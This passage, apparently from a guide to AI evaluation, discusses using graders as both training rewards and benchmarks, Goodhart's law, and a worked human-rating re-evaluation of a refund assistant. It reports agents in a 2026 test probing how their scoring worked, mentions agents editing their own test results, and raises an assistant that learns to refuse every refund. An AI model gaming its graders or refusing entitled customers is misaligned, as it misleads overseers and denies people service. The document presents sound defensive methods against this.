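With these precautions, the same check can serve both training and evaluation. Xie and colleagues rewarded correct final answers in training and counted them again on six maths benchmarks, where an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 53.4% to 72.5%. Checking final answers also let them compare training graders fairly, and accuracy was still 71.0% with a much smaller grader.

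A reward can also reasonably be used to compare models that have never trained on it. EIBench, for example, uses one formula as both benchmark and reward. It can compare existing models as fairly as any other benchmark with the same grader, but it cannot fairly compare them with a model trained on that formula. A model has trained on a reward indirectly if its developers used that reward to select its training examples or trained it to imitate a model optimised for that reward.

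Teams also need the training score for routine monitoring. A score that doesn't rise suggests that training isn't working, and a sudden jump is a reason to read some of the model's replies. A steady rise shows only that the model is getting better at earning the reward.

### What research on metrics and reward models can share

Gehrmann found that fewer than 10% of citations in papers on evaluation metrics and reward models go to the other field, and that researchers overlook useful methods as a result. For example, nobody had tried an existing translation metric on a reward-model benchmark of difficult translation pairs. CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse than GPT-4o from Chinese to English, at 59% against 77%.

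Metric researchers distinguish between ranking whole systems and ranking individual replies, and a grader can do one well and the other badly. Training depends on comparing replies to the same prompt, so a grader that ranks systems well may still make a poor reward. Metric researchers also test calibration, which here means whether score differences match differences in quality. Reward-model benchmarks, by contrast, often check only whether the best reply gets the highest score.

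Researchers who work on evaluation metrics can also learn from reward-model research. One study that Gehrmann cites found that a reward model's worst results predicted training success better than its average did. Reward-model researchers also replace outdated models quickly, while some evaluation metrics stay in use long after better ones exist.

Gehrmann recommends sharing methods between training and evaluation but not using the same tool for both, because a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law).

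### Protecting the scoring code

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a July 2026 cybersecurity test tried to learn how the scoring worked. Teams should therefore keep scoring code where the tested system cannot read or change it.

If an agent can edit its own test results, even an exact checker's scores are unreliable. The grader should therefore run on a separate machine, under an account that the agent cannot use, and work from a copy of the transcript and final database. That machine should also hold the rubric, the correct answers and the reference grader's instructions.

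### Re-evaluating the refund assistant with 200 human ratings

Suppose the refund team used its own grader as the training reward and can now afford 200 human ratings. It first uses the old scenarios and a reference grader to choose its final checkpoint, then makes no further changes. Someone who neither wrote the rubric nor trained the assistant then writes 90 new requests for forbidden refunds, each describing a different situation rather than varying a template.

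Both versions of the assistant answer all 90 requests, which takes 180 ratings. A second person also rates 20 of the replies. Twenty replies are too few to estimate kappa precisely, but enough to reveal a badly unclear criterion.

The raters see the replies in random order, without being told which version of the assistant wrote each one or how any grader judged it. They first decide whether the company should send the reply, then mark the four criteria, so that the rubric does not influence their overall judgement. If the trained assistant meets more criteria but the raters would send fewer of its replies, the rubric is missing something important.

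The training grader rates the same 180 replies. Suppose it again reports a rise from 60% to 80%. The human ratings could explain that rise in very different ways:

| | The assistant improved | Only the grader's errors changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training grader's pass rate | 60% to 80% | 60% to 80% |
| Human pass rate | 50% to 83% | 50% to 50% |
| Training grader's specificity | 0.70 to 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.30 |

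Ninety pairs are enough to tell these cases apart. If 18 requests improve and 18 get worse, the 95% interval for the true change runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 13, which rules out the 20-point gain that the grader reported. The fall in specificity would also be clear, at 0.40 with a margin of about 0.19. In an intermediate case, with 27 requests improving and 9 getting worse, the gain is 20 points, with an interval from 8 to 32 and p = 0.004.

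The team should also test about 60 requests where the customer is entitled to a refund, to catch an assistant that has learned to refuse everyone. If the assistant can issue refunds in a test database, a program can check whether it did, so this part needs no human ratings.

The reference grader should also rate the 180 replies. If its errors are similar for both versions of the assistant, the team can use it to monitor later versions, with occasional human ratings to correct its average score. If the team changes the assistant after seeing these results, it can keep the 90 requests for development but will need new requests for its next published score.
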